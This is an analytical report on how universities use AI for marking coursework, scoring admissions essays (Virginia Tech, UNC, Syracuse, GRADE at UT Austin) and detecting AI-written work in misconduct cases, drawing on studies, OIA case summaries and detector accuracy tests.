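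Training on local examples made the models far more robust to harsh instructions. After the researchers trained five small open models on about 3,900 answers that people had already graded, such instructions changed the models' average error by at most 0.32 points. This training requires many answers carefully marked by people, so a university can't use it to avoid human marking altogether.

### Essays at three British universities

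Essays are harder to mark than code, and the results are worse. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) collected 761 pieces of psychology coursework and exam writing from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham, with official marks on the usual British scale from 0 to 100. In March 2026, three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) marked them without seeing any graded examples. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best of 27 sets of instructions for each model, and tested the models on the other 608.

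The table gives the best result at each university from any single model or combination of models. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last row is a rough calculation that assumes the marks follow a bell curve.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
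|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments tested | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.616 | 0.420 | 0.345 |
| Same degree class as the human mark | 63% | 57% | 37% |
| Average error, in marks | 5.0 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| Average error if every assignment got the university's average mark | 7.2 | 5.6 | 8.9 |

The models' average error was five marks, but at Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan they came only about half a mark closer to the human marks than a program that didn't read the essays (last row). The kappa figures show that the models could partly distinguish better essays from worse ones, but they used very little of the scale. When human markers put two assignments ten marks apart, the models separated them by only about three.

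This squeezing distorts marks most for the best and worst work. On average, the models marked first-class assignments about 12 marks too low and those below 50 about 12 marks too high. An essay that a human marked at 75 would typically get about 63 and drop a degree class, while one marked at 45 would get about 57 and gain one. If Melbourne's lecturers accepted such marks unchanged, opting out would typically raise a strong student's mark and lower a weak student's.

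A second human marker would also squeeze the marks somewhat, because the first marker will have overrated some of the top essays and the second will tend to mark those lower. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research in which pairs of markers on a British psychology degree had correlations between 0.47 and 0.93. Even at 0.47, if both markers spread their marks equally widely, a ten-mark gap between essays from the first marker would shrink to an average of 4.7 marks from the second. Human inconsistency therefore can't explain all of the models' squeezing.

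Explicitly telling the models not to bunch marks in the middle did not improve any of them, and neither did giving them the university's full rubric, which made Gemini considerably worse. Adding a fixed number of marks corrected Claude's general severity, but stretching the scale to restore the spread of marks magnified individual errors.

Using several models didn't solve the problem either. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. In some of these cases the models may have been right and the human marker wrong, since each assignment had only one official mark. But the models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. A university that checks one model's mark against another's may only be confirming a mistake that both models make.

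The differences between universities matter as much as the averages. The models' average error was higher at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. Manchester Metropolitan had more marks at the extremes, where models do badly, but this explained only about an eighth of the gap. Even on work of the same standard, the models were less accurate there, for reasons the study couldn't identify. Manchester Metropolitan could therefore have learned very little from a good result at Cambridge. Newer models, or models that have seen local examples, may do better, but a university would still have to test them on its own students' work.

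AI's difficulties with marking may extend beyond essays to subjects with right answers. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026), a small study of a discrete mathematics exam, compared marks from six model configurations with human marks for 28 students. All six came closer to the human marks when the instructions were lenient about partial credit. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error on the exam total fell from 12.66 points to 8.00, but the correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. This suggests that the overall level of its marks became more accurate while it became worse at distinguishing stronger students from weaker ones, although with 28 students the fall in correlation could be due to chance. Even 0.58, the highest correlation in the study, is well below the 0.87 between the human graders of the computer vision exam.

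### What agreement shows about a mark

A mark is valid if it measures what the assignment was supposed to test, such as whether a student can evaluate psychological evidence. Agreement between a model's marks and human markers' is indirect evidence of validity, because the marks may match for other reasons. Good students tend to write longer essays with a richer vocabulary, so a program that rewarded length and vocabulary would agree with human markers fairly often without measuring how well students evaluate evidence.

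Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each text, including its length, vocabulary, sentence structure and errors. Together with the university the work came from, these features accounted for 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks and 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Part of that difference arises because combining the models' marks removes random variation, but the figure for each model alone was still between 32% and 36.5%. People also gave higher marks to longer, denser work, so most of the difference was a matter of degree. However, sentence complexity and readability helped to predict the models' marks but had no detectable relationship with the human ones.

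Rewarding style is unfair to students who know the subject but write less fluently, perhaps because English is their second language. Students who know that a model marks their work can also easily exploit this by asking another model to polish their sentences. Differences in style that once reflected ability will then shrink, and the model's marks may agree less with human markers' than they did when the university tested it on essays written for human readers.

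Disagreement between a model and a grader is also ambiguous, because the human mark may be wrong. In the computer vision exam, the average difference between two graders ranged from 0.85 points in the most consistent pair to 3.55 in the least consistent. A model that disagreed with a grader from one of the less consistent pairs might well have been right.

Agreement figures can't show whether a model is responding to an essay's argument, so a university that wants to know whether machine marks are valid needs other tests. It could have several experts mark the same essays independently, then look closely at those where the experts agree with each other but the model's mark differs. It could also take a good essay and reverse one step in the argument, leaving the prose as fluent as before. An examiner who follows the argument will lower the mark. If the model doesn't, it was probably responding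 to something else.

None of these tests makes a model's mark an academic judgment about a particular student. The 63% rate of agreement on degree class at Cambridge was calculated across 106 assignments. When a student appeals, someone has to read her assignment to find out whether it falls in the other 37%.

### Feedback after the mark

AI can help a marker without proposing a mark. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tested this in an advanced machine learning course in fall 2025. The course had 11 teaching assistants, and 88 students agreed to take part. The teaching assistants had to grade each answer, but written comments were optional and had always been rare.

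The instructors worried that assistants would rely too heavily on AI, so the researchers kept it out of the grading. An assistant graded each answer and confirmed that she had finished. For a random half of the answers, she then saw a draft comment from a language model, which she could use, edit or ignore. The same assistant graded every answer to a given question, so the comparison didn't depend on who was more generous with comments.

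The AI drafts raised the share of answers that received feedback by 10.8 percentage points. Among the answers for which the researchers had timings, assistants commented on about 22% without a draft and 32% with one. Students found both kinds of comment equally useful, with average ratings of 3.47 and 3.48 out of 5. Three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which had started from a draft. They preferred the AI-assisted comment in 65 pairs, mostly because it was more specific, and the unassisted one in 4.

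The assistants spent about 10.6 seconds longer on the feedback stage for each answer when a draft appeared, which adds up to roughly four hours over the 1,410 answers with drafts. That seems a modest amount of extra time for the additional comments, but a university that bought such a tool to cut its marking costs would be disappointed. The assistants also used the drafts less over time. On answers with drafts, they used the draft in 60% of their comments in the first homework and in 34% by the fourth, and one admitted to having stopped reading the drafts when the end of the semester got busy.

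The drafts also acted as a check on the grades. For 3.9% of the answers with drafts (about 55), the assistant reported that she would have given a lower grade after seeing the draft. This difference was visible because the assistants had already committed to a grade. Several said the drafts noted errors they had missed. The study doesn't establish how many of the lower grades would have been right.

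If the homework counted toward the final grade, Sydney's rules would prohibit this arrangement, because they require a human marker to decide on the first version of the feedback. An assistant could still write a comment first and then ask an approved tool for more. But the assistants in the experiment often knew what was wrong with an answer and found it hard to put into words, so having something to start from helped them most. A rule that makes the marker write first would protect her independence but would lose many of the extra comments, even though in this course she had already decided the grade on her own.

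## Admissions

A student may point out a wrong mark on an essay, but rejected applicants rarely see how their essays were scored, so the admissions office has to find most scoring errors itself. Virginia Tech, a large public university, has long used a second score to catch these errors, and since 2025 an AI model has supplied it.

### Virginia Tech's second reader

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. Two people used to score each one on a 12-point scale, and a third person read it if their scores were more than four points apart. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* on the 2025–26 admissions cycle explain that one person and one AI model now score each essay. A second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points.

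| First score | Second score | Old rule, two people | New rule, a person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | Scores stand | Scores stand |
| 9 | 6 | Scores stand | Second person reads |
| 9 | 5 | Scores stand | Second person reads |
| 9 | 4 | Third person reads | Second person reads |

The new rule works well for catching one reader's lapse. Suppose a tired reader skips a paragraph and gives a 5 to an essay that most readers would give a 9. If the AI gives it a 9, another person will read the essay. Under the old rule, both scores would have stood.

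Halving the threshold makes the check only a little stricter, however. Two readers' scores differ because both readers make errors. Gecker reports that the university trained the model on past essays and the scoring rubric, so the model probably gives something close to an average reader's score. If it did this perfectly, only the human reader's error would be left in the gap. A four-point gap between two equally reliable readers would then be about as unusual as a 2.8-point gap between a reader and the model.

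The rule can't catch an error that the reader and the model share. If an essay deserves a 9 but the reader gives it a 6 and the model a 5, the scores stand. Two people can share a prejudice too, but a model trained on past scores will also learn any prejudice that past readers shared.

Suspicion of AI writing could lead human readers and AI models to make the same mistake. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes an experiment in which five admissions staff at one university rated 100 essays, half of them written by AI, for quality and for how likely AI was to have written them. The researchers had matched the applicants on observable characteristics. Most of the staff could tell the two kinds of essay apart, but imperfectly. A reader who marks down essays that sound like AI will therefore sometimes penalize an applicant who wrote every word, and a model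 trained on such readers' scores may do the same.

As in marking, agreement is little evidence that the model can judge essays. A program that gave every essay a 7 would trigger a second human reading only when the first reader gave a 4 or less, or a 10 or more. If most essays fall between those scores, the program would appear to confirm most of the human scores without reading anything. Small differences can also add up. If a reader scores each of an applicant's four essays two points below the model, the total is eight points lower, out of a possible 48, and no review is triggered.

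Virginia Tech says the model is meant to confirm the human score, "not replace" it, and that admissions professionals make every final decision. The model has still replaced a reader, because two people used to read every essay and now only one does unless the scores diverge. When they don't diverge, the applicant loses a second human opinion, including anything the second reader might have noticed that a score doesn't record, such as a hint that the applicant is in danger at home.

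The university's description omits two details that affect the AI's influence: whether its score can change the final score, and whether readers enter their own scores before seeing it. If a reader gives an essay a 9 and the AI gives it a 7, the score should stay at 9 if the AI only confirms the human score, but averaging the two would lower it to 8 and make the AI part of the scoring. If readers see the AI's score first, anchoring will bring their scores closer to it, and fewer essays will reach a second person.

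### The 8,000 hours

Juan Espinoza, Virginia Tech's vice provost for enrollment management, told Gecker that the AI reader would save "at least 8,000 hours" based on the previous year's applications. The university had received 57,622 applications, each with four essays. The AI replaces one human reading of each essay, and a reading takes two minutes on average, so it would save eight minutes per applicant, or about 7,683 hours in total. Espinoza's estimate is therefore about right, and the saving is about 38 hours for each of the university's 200 readers.

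"At least" is harder to justify because the calculation leaves out the extra readings that the stricter threshold causes. Suppose 5% of essays went to a third person under the old rule and 15% go to a second person under the new one. The extra readings would take 768 hours and reduce the saving to about 6,900 hours. Virginia Tech's FAQs don't give the actual percentages.

The university also says that AI lets it speed up reviews without raising application fees. At a guessed rate of $20 an hour for readers, 7,683 hours would cost about $154,000, or $2.67 per application. That is a small sum per applicant, though finding and training enough readers may be harder than paying them. Virginia Tech expected to use the time saved to send decisions a month earlier. It could instead have used all of that time by having the remaining reader spend four minutes on each essay.

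Universities can also save time by asking for less writing. If Virginia Tech had kept two human readers and dropped two of its four essays, it would have saved the same 7,683 hours. Georgia Tech is ending its supplemental essay for students entering in fall 2027 because its admissions leaders decided the essay no longer did much to distinguish applicants, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia Tech simplifies admissions by removing supplemental essay* (2026). The universities of Georgia, North Carolina and Virginia are dropping theirs too. Dropping an essay loses information, but there is little reason for a person or a machine to score one that rarely affects a decision.

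The University of Michigan has kept its application essays and hired more people to read them. It received over 115,000 undergraduate applications for fall 2026 and spends $500,000 a year on 125 to 150 part-time readers, according to Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays*. That comes to about $4.35 per application, not counting permanent staff.

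### What other universities give to AI

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) used AI on essays before Virginia Tech did. In January 2025, UNC's student newspaper reported that the university used AI to evaluate applicants' grammar and writing style. Gecker describes a barrage of complaints from applicants, parents and students. The Colleges4us article *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping College Admissions* dates the practice to 2019, but that date needs better evidence. After the criticism, UNC updated its admissions website to say that AI programs provide "data points" about the essay and transcript. ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges* reports that trained people evaluate every application and a member of the admissions committee makes the final decision.

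UNC's term "data points" could mean a count of spelling errors or a score for style, and an applicant would probably care which. It is also unclear from UNC's wording when evaluators see the data. Applicants to Virginia Tech can at least learn from its published rule what happens when the person and the AI disagree.

Syracuse University announced in fall 2026 that AI would "conduct the first review" of applicants' transcripts. The AI will convert grades to a uniform scale, gather information about the applicant's high school and draft a short summary to attach to the application, according to Higher Ed Dive. Admissions staff will still review every application and make every decision. They can also ask the AI questions about an applicant's file.

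Being able to ask questions helps only a reader who suspects something is missing. The officer who put Ines Duarte on the waiting list could have asked whether she had repeated a course, but nothing on his screen gave him a reason to. Syracuse would reduce this risk if its readers opened the transcript before the summary, or if the summary linked each statement to the page it came from. The university tested its process on past applications from which it had removed personal information. That protects privacy, but depending on what the university removed, it may have made it impossible to check whether the AI made more mistakes with some groups of applicants than others.

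Georgia Tech uses AI to help staff review transcripts and transfer credits. It has also tested a tool for finding low-income students who don't realize they qualify for a federal Pell Grant. This use is safer than most because a mistaken flag wastes a few minutes, and a student the tool misses is no worse off, provided that staff keep looking for eligible students in other ways.

| University | What AI does | What people do |
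|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech | Scores each essay | Score each essay once, read it again if the scores diverge, and decide |
| UNC | Supplies data on the essay and transcript | Evaluate every application and decide |
| Syracuse | Reviews the transcript first, drafts a summary and answers questions | Review every application and decide |
| Georgia Tech | Helps to review transcripts and transfer credits | Decide |
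| University of Pennsylvania | Checks files, helps to interpret grading scales and assists with transfer credit | Confirm each result, evaluate applicants and decide |
| University of Southern California (USC) | Nothing | Everything |

USC doesn't use AI even to calculate grade averages or summarize parts of an application, according to Robin's post *Humanizing the Admission Process* on the admissions office's blog. About 45 counselors read its applications. The University of California's campuses also rely on human readers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026). All of the universities in the table promise to leave final decisions to people, so that promise is of almost no use to an applicant comparing them.

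### Is interpreting a grading scale administrative?

The University of Pennsylvania says in *Integrity and AI Use in the Admissions Process* that it uses AI only for work that is "administrative rather than evaluative". Its examples include checking that an application is complete and making sure that staff interpret transcripts and grading scales consistently. Staff confirm each result before it affects the applicant's file.

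Checking for a missing form is clearly administrative, but interpreting a grading scale may not be. Suppose an applicant from a French school has an average of 14 out of 20, which is a good result in France. A simple conversion makes it 70%, which is about a C-minus at many American schools. If AI enters the converted grade in her file, she will look like a weak student before anyone evaluates her. The person who later rates her academic record may rate it too low, even after reading it carefully.

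Whether converting grades is administrative work depends on who decided what the grades mean. If admissions staff have agreed that a French 14 counts as roughly an A-minus, software that looks up the equivalent is applying their judgment. If the AI works out the equivalent itself, perhaps from the school's reputation or earlier applicants' grades, it is judging how good the student's work was. Syracuse's uniform scale raises the same problem, as does any system that decides how much extra credit to give for an advanced course.

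Staff at Penn's confirmation step can correct a bad grade conversion only if they see the original grade as well as the converted "C-minus", and know the school's grading scale or can look it up. The same error will affect every applicant from that school, so checking one file properly could correct all of them.

The University of Pennsylvania used "administrative" differently in its *Guidelines for Admissions Policies and Procedures* (1980), which divide admissions into setting policy, administering it and monitoring the results. The administrative part includes "differentiating among" applicants, so it covers nearly all the evaluation of individual applicants. The guidelines also advise that at least two people help evaluate each applicant whenever possible, and that the record name everyone who took part in the judgment and give its basis. The same record-keeping rule would be useful for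 AI, because a later reviewer could see which facts came from software.

The University of Washington Graduate School's *Guidance on the Use of AI for Graduate Admissions Committees* (2026) lets AI explain an international grading system as background information. The reviewer sees both the original grade and the explanation, and makes the comparison herself. The guidance warns that AI may misread international transcripts and that even uses that don't evaluate applicants can be unfair. For example, software might report a document as missing because its format is unfamiliar. The guidance therefore requires a person to verify every flag, summary and alert.

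The University of Washington also bars AI from ranking, selecting or eliminating graduate applicants and from making subjective judgments about their potential. One example it gives of work only people should do is scoring against a rubric, so a graduate program there couldn't copy Virginia Tech's essay process. The guidance isn't entirely consistent about when AI's role ends. Committees are to record that it ends before any reviewer makes a judgment, yet AI may also point out inconsistent ratings, which don't exist until reviewers have made their judgments. The second rule is more sensible, since a check on finished ratings is less likely to influence them than a summary that reviewers read first.

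### GRADE at the University of Texas

The University of Texas at Austin went much further than any of these universities. From about 2013, its computer science department used a model called GRADE to help choose doctoral students. The number of applications had grown far faster than the number of professors available to read them. Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen developed the model there and described it in *GRADE: Machine Learning Support for Graduate Admissions*.

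GRADE used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model gives each feature of an application a weight, adds up the weights to get a total, s, and converts s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). In an invented example, an applicant with a total of −1 has a 27% probability of admission. If a degree from an elite university has a weight of 1, an otherwise identical applicant with such a degree has a total of 0 and a probability of 50%. GRADE's features included grades, test scores, the standing of the applicant's previous university and words in the recommendation letters.

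The developers calculated the weights from the committee's past decisions. GRADE therefore estimated how likely the committee was to admit someone, not how well that person would do in the program. It converted this probability into a score like the ones human reviewers gave and listed the features that had influenced the score most. Professors could then look briefly at applicants with very high or very low scores and spend most of their time on those in between.

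Waters and Miikkulainen reported that using AI scores to guide one department's admissions reviews cut the number of full reviews per applicant by 71% and total reviewing time by at least 74%. At least one person still looked at every application. The department therefore met the usual requirement for a human in the loop, and its applicants were better off than those whose files no one opens. But an applicant with a low score had to impress a reviewer who expected to reject her and was supposed to decide quickly.

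GRADE attracted little attention outside the field until its developers gave a talk to physicists at the University of Maryland in late 2020. Graduate students and others then criticized it on Twitter for repeating the committee's past preferences and making it harder for underrepresented groups to get in. This could happen through recommendation letters, where words such as "best", "award" and "research" raised an applicant's predicted chances, while "good", "class", "programming" and "technology" lowered them. Even an able student at a small college with no research laboratory is likely to have letters about her classes.

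By then the department had already stopped using GRADE. The department acknowledged on Twitter that such systems can encode bias, and told Inside Higher Ed, which reported on the dispute in December 2020, that the software had become difficult to maintain. It isn't clear which reason mattered more. Most of the criticism came after the decision, so it can't have caused it, though the department may have had similar worries of its own.

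The critics' strongest point is that GRADE learned from the committee's past decisions. If the committee had undervalued certain applicants for years, the model would have learned to do the same, and a high rate of agreement with the committee would have looked like success. The time savings show that professors did less reading, but not that they chose the same students they would have chosen with full reviews, or better ones. The department could have tested this with blind reviews of a sample of low-scoring applicants.

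Georgia Tech has also experimented with machine learning that, like GRADE, replicates admissions decisions, according to USC's *Balancing the potentials and pitfalls of AI in college admissions*. Virginia Tech's model only scores essays and doesn't predict whether applicants will get in. But it also learned from past applications, and a person has to notice if it has learned the wrong patterns from them.

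### What admissions bodies advise

The National Association for College Admission Counseling (NACAC), the main American association for admissions staff and school counselors, added a section on AI to its ethics guide in fall 2025. As Gecker quotes it, the guide urges colleges to use AI in a way that fits "shared values of transparency, integrity, fairness and respect for student dignity". These values are too general to help an admissions director decide whether an AI system may score an essay, or how far apart two scores should be before another person reads it.

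*Admissions in the Age of AI*, a conference session listed by the American Association of Collegiate Registrars and Admissions Officers (AACRAO), offers a framework of transparency, human oversight and fit with the institution's mission. Espinoza is one of the two presenters, and the session uses Virginia Tech as its case study. It should be useful to other colleges, but it isn't official advice from the association or an independent assessment of the university's process.

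A post on the Law School Admission Council website suggests that AI can check transcripts for minimum grades and look for "red flags" in recommendations, leaving staff more time for the parts of an application that reveal most about the person. Checking for a minimum grade is simple if the scale is clear, but identifying a red flag requires judgment, because a teacher who calls a student "stubborn" may mean it as praise. The University of Washington, by contrast, gives reviewing letters as an example of work to leave to people.

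### Whether outcomes changed for some groups

None of the universities discussed here appears to have published an audit of how admission rates for different groups of applicants changed after it introduced AI. Virginia Tech announced that researchers had spent three years developing and testing its approach, had tested the model for accuracy and fairness, and would continue to monitor it. This is more preparation than most universities describe, but outsiders haven't seen the test results and so can't assess them.

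Research on other kinds of essays gives some reason for concern about AI scoring in admissions. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) found that both language models and an older type of scoring software gave English-language learners scores that differed from human scores. The gaps were larger overall for the older software and subtler for the language models. The Hechinger Report describes research at ETS, a testing company, in which ChatGPT's scores appeared biased against Asian American students. An earlier ETS system had instead inflated scores on an English test for students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. A university therefore can't assume that a new model will have the same bias as the last one, or even one in the same direction.

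Developers can try to prevent such bias. Chalkbeat's *How researchers see AI helping university admissions officers comb through college essays* (2023) describes a research model that learned from admissions officers' ratings of seven characteristics, including teamwork and intrinsic motivation. Its designers wanted it to show no preference for any racial, gender or socioeconomic background, and one of them said it had the potential to avoid bias. But even a model that scores essays equally well for every group can affect their admission unequally. If one group's applicants are more often close to the cutoff, more of them will lose a place because of the same small scoring error.

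Researchers could study the effect of the change at Virginia Tech by going back to earlier years, when every essay had two human scores, and replacing one of them with the model's. They could then see whose essay results would have changed, and whether some groups lost more than others. Comparing admission rates before and after the change wouldn't isolate its effect, because the university moved its early application deadline from November 15 to November 1 in the same year, which could also have changed who applied.

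The university could also check the current process by having a second person, who sees neither score, read a random 1% of the essays on which the first reader and the AI agree. Even if the first reader and the AI agreed on every essay, this would take about 77 hours for 2,300 readings, or 1% of the time that the AI saves. A group that wrote a tenth of those essays would have about 230 in the sample, probably enough to detect an average difference of half a point. The check would also be the only routine way to find essays that both the first reader and the AI had misjudged.

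## Misconduct findings and AI detectors

When a lecturer suspects that an enrolled student's work was written by AI, the university has to make an accusation and prove it, whereas an admissions reader with the same suspicion about an essay can lower its score without telling anyone. A person or a panel normally decides a misconduct case, so the process meets a human-in-the-loop requirement almost automatically. The requirement doesn't settle how much weight the decision-maker should give the AI detector score that often started the case.

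### Signal, evidence and finding

A signal is a reason to look more closely. Evidence is information that bears on whether a particular student broke a particular rule, and that the student can examine and answer. A finding is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that the student broke the rule. The usual standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning the panel must think it more likely than not that the student broke the rule.

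When plagiarism software highlights a paragraph that matches a published article, the match is a signal. Comparing the paragraph with the article provides evidence, because the student can respond to it, for example by pointing out that she cited the article in the next line. An AI detector provides no article to compare with the essay. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that nobody can cross-check a detector's output in this way.

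Even a correct AI detector score doesn't establish misconduct, because the student may have disclosed the AI use, as InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026) notes.

An AI detector's percentage is easy to misread. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) asks whether "98% AI-generated" means the probability that AI wrote the essay or the fraction of the text that looks like AI. Turnitin's percentage is a fraction of the text. The readers who saw 22% beside Ines Duarte's admissions essay had no way of knowing which it meant.

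### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays and 100 of them broke the rules by having AI write theirs. A detector flags 80% of those 100 essays and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900. That makes 80 correct flags and 18 wrong ones, so a flagged student has about an 82% chance of having broken the rules. A lecturer who hears that the detector wrongly flags 2% of honest essays could easily think that chance is 98%.

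The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the false-positive rate f (the share of honest essays that the detector flags) and the base rate b (the share of students who broke the rules). If d is the detection rate, the share of correct flags is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). In the table, only one number changes at a time.

| Per 1,000 essays | Original example | Group with more false positives | Group with fewer rule-breakers |
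|---|---|---|---|
| Essays that break the rules | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Correct flags | 80 | 80 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 18 | 90 | about 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 47% | 45% |

The same score can therefore make guilt likely for one student and slightly unlikely for another, and the score doesn't show which group a student belongs to.

A panel that treated the 82% as enough on its own to satisfy the balance of probabilities would find against all 98 flagged students, including the 18 honest ones, whatever they said about their own essays. The 82% also depends on a base rate that no university knows, since students who cheat successfully leave no record of it. A panel can usually learn more by looking at a student's notes or talking to her, so it has little excuse for relying on the score alone.

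A student's risk of being wrongly flagged also grows over a degree. If errors were independent, a student who submitted 24 honest essays would have a 38% chance of at least one wrong flag at the 2% rate. In practice, errors probably cluster among certain students, because a writing style that triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again. A second flag against the same student is then much weaker evidence of misconduct than it appears.

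### What the OIA expects of universities

The July 2025 *Casework note* from the OIA, the ombudsman for England and Wales, puts the burden on the university to prove that the student did what it accuses her of. The university should tell her in writing which rule she may have broken and why it thinks so, and give her all the relevant evidence, including any detector report.

A detector report gives a student little to respond to, because it highlights sentences without explaining what is wrong with them. The OIA's further advice to identify what in the work raised the suspicion is more useful to the student, who can then explain an odd reference or a sudden change of topic.

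The OIA expects decision-makers to understand the software's strengths and limits and to weigh its output against other evidence. That evidence may include a viva (an oral examination on the submitted work), which should allow for how long ago the student wrote the work. She should also have a chance to explain how she prepared it and to supply notes or drafts. If decision-makers compare the submission with her earlier work, they should tell her which pieces they used.

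Universities should also consider whether a suspicion reflects bias against the writing style of students who are disabled or whose first language isn't English. They should give clear reasons for the finding, explain why a lesser penalty would not be enough, and keep reliable records.

### Four decisions that people made

The OIA published six case summaries with the note. In four of them, a detector helped start the case or featured in it, people then decided against the student, and the student complained to the OIA.

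In case CS072501, a disciplinary panel considered an essay by a student with autism, who could not attend because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement. The panel compared the essay with other examples of the student's work, found misconduct and gave it zero. The OIA accepted that the panel had engaged with the essay and had not relied only on the detector. It still upheld the complaint because the panel had not shared all the work it used for comparison, had not properly considered the student's planning and notes, and had given too few reasons for its finding and penalty. The university then reconsidered the case and decided that there had been no misconduct.

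This panel did more independent work than a lecturer who clicks "Confirm". But comparing essays produces reliable evidence only if the student has a chance to explain the differences, which might come from a new subject or a tutor's help. This student couldn't comment on the essays the panel had withheld.

In case CS072502, an international student attended a viva after Turnitin flagged some coursework. The university decided that the student didn't understand the work well enough to have written it, and gave a mark of zero. The OIA upheld the complaint because the university had shared no evidence before the viva, had not let the student explain how they had done the work, and had relied on the viva alone. The university had also dismissed the appeal without seriously considering the student's points, including that they had used Grammarly, a writing tool, believing the rules allowed it.

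A viva is direct evidence of what a student understands on the day. It's weaker evidence of authorship, because an honest student can forget an essay after a few months, and someone who submitted AI-written work can study it before the viva. The student in this case had raised the problem of delay.

The panel in case CS072504 had a full transcript of the student's viva and misreported it. The university said the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed only that the student had looked up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language. The panel had also failed to ask for drafts, which its procedures required, or to consider whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA asked the university to reconsider the allegations, but upheld the complaint only in part because a separate finding of collusion was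 reasonable, as someone else had helped the student more than the proofreading policy allowed.

Having the primary document didn't protect this student, because the panel misread it. The collusion finding was sounder because it rested on comparing a known act with a written rule.

In case CS072505, the evidence was stronger than a detector score. A postgraduate's essay cited sources that didn't exist, which language models often invent. The student blamed poor record-keeping and produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university still found misconduct, without showing why it had rejected this explanation. The OIA invited the university to settle, and the university offered to consider the matter afresh. The OIA didn't decide whether the student had used AI, so the university could find misconduct again if it gave proper reasons.

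By contrast, the OIA rejected the complaint in case CS072503. The student told the examiners in a viva that AI had helped with the dissertation, but had not declared this on the submission form. The university had looked at draft notes and the student's written and spoken responses, and applied a policy that explained which uses of AI were improper. The OIA was equally cautious about detectors when a student relied on one to support a complaint that feedback was written by AI.

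People made all of these decisions, and adding another person to the four flawed ones would not have supplied the missing evidence or reasons. The OIA chose the summaries as lessons, so they can't show how common such failures are. The OIA's *Annual Report 2025* says that it found 61% of complaints about academic discipline not justified, and that its casework involving generative AI had not grown rapidly.

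### How accurate current detectors are

The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 study in *Patterns*, in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. The same detectors were almost always right about essays by American eighth graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

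The likely reason is that the detectors responded to predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices sound more native, the average share flagged fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays less likely to be flagged. These results are for 2023 products, and a panel shouldn't treat 61.3% as the error rate of a current one.

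Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, did far better in recent tests. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports results for both on essays that applicants to an American master's program submitted before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Pangram wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.3% of applicants, and GPTZero did so for 0.8%, counting only its high-confidence results. The researchers found no sign that GPTZero's error rate was higher for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test.

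These low rates depended on how the researchers counted labels and prepared the essays. Both detectors have a "mixed" label for text by a person and AI together, and counting it as AI use raised the error rates considerably. The researchers also removed headers, essay prompts and stray formatting, which changed the label on 1,015 essays across all years, 865 of them from AI to not AI. A lecturer who uploads a file with the assignment question still at the top may therefore get a flag that the student's own words would not have produced.

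Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the same two products on 642 abstracts of published research. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1%. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the abstracts or write new ones, and ran the results through a "humanizer", software that disguises AI text.

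| Text tested | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 15% | 9% |
| Existing abstracts that AI reworded | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from the article | 97% | 84–85% |
| AI versions after the humanizer | 2–3% | 4% |

Flags on the recent original abstracts may be correct, because nobody knows which researchers used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of those in chemistry. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or their prose may look more like a language model's.

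The last row is the most damaging for detectors. A student who runs an AI essay through a humanizer will probably avoid being flagged, while one who wrote her own draft and asked AI to improve it may well be flagged. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than evasion. Whether the editing counts as honest depends on the university's rules, since the researchers asked the model to rewrite the prose, which goes well beyond correcting grammar and is prohibited by some lecturers. They also tested abstracts, not student essays.

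Good results for two products don't carry over to others. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examines false positives on non-native academic writing across 13 publicly available detectors, which use at least three different approaches. Turnitin has reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. The evidence of bias against autistic students is still anecdotal, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*.

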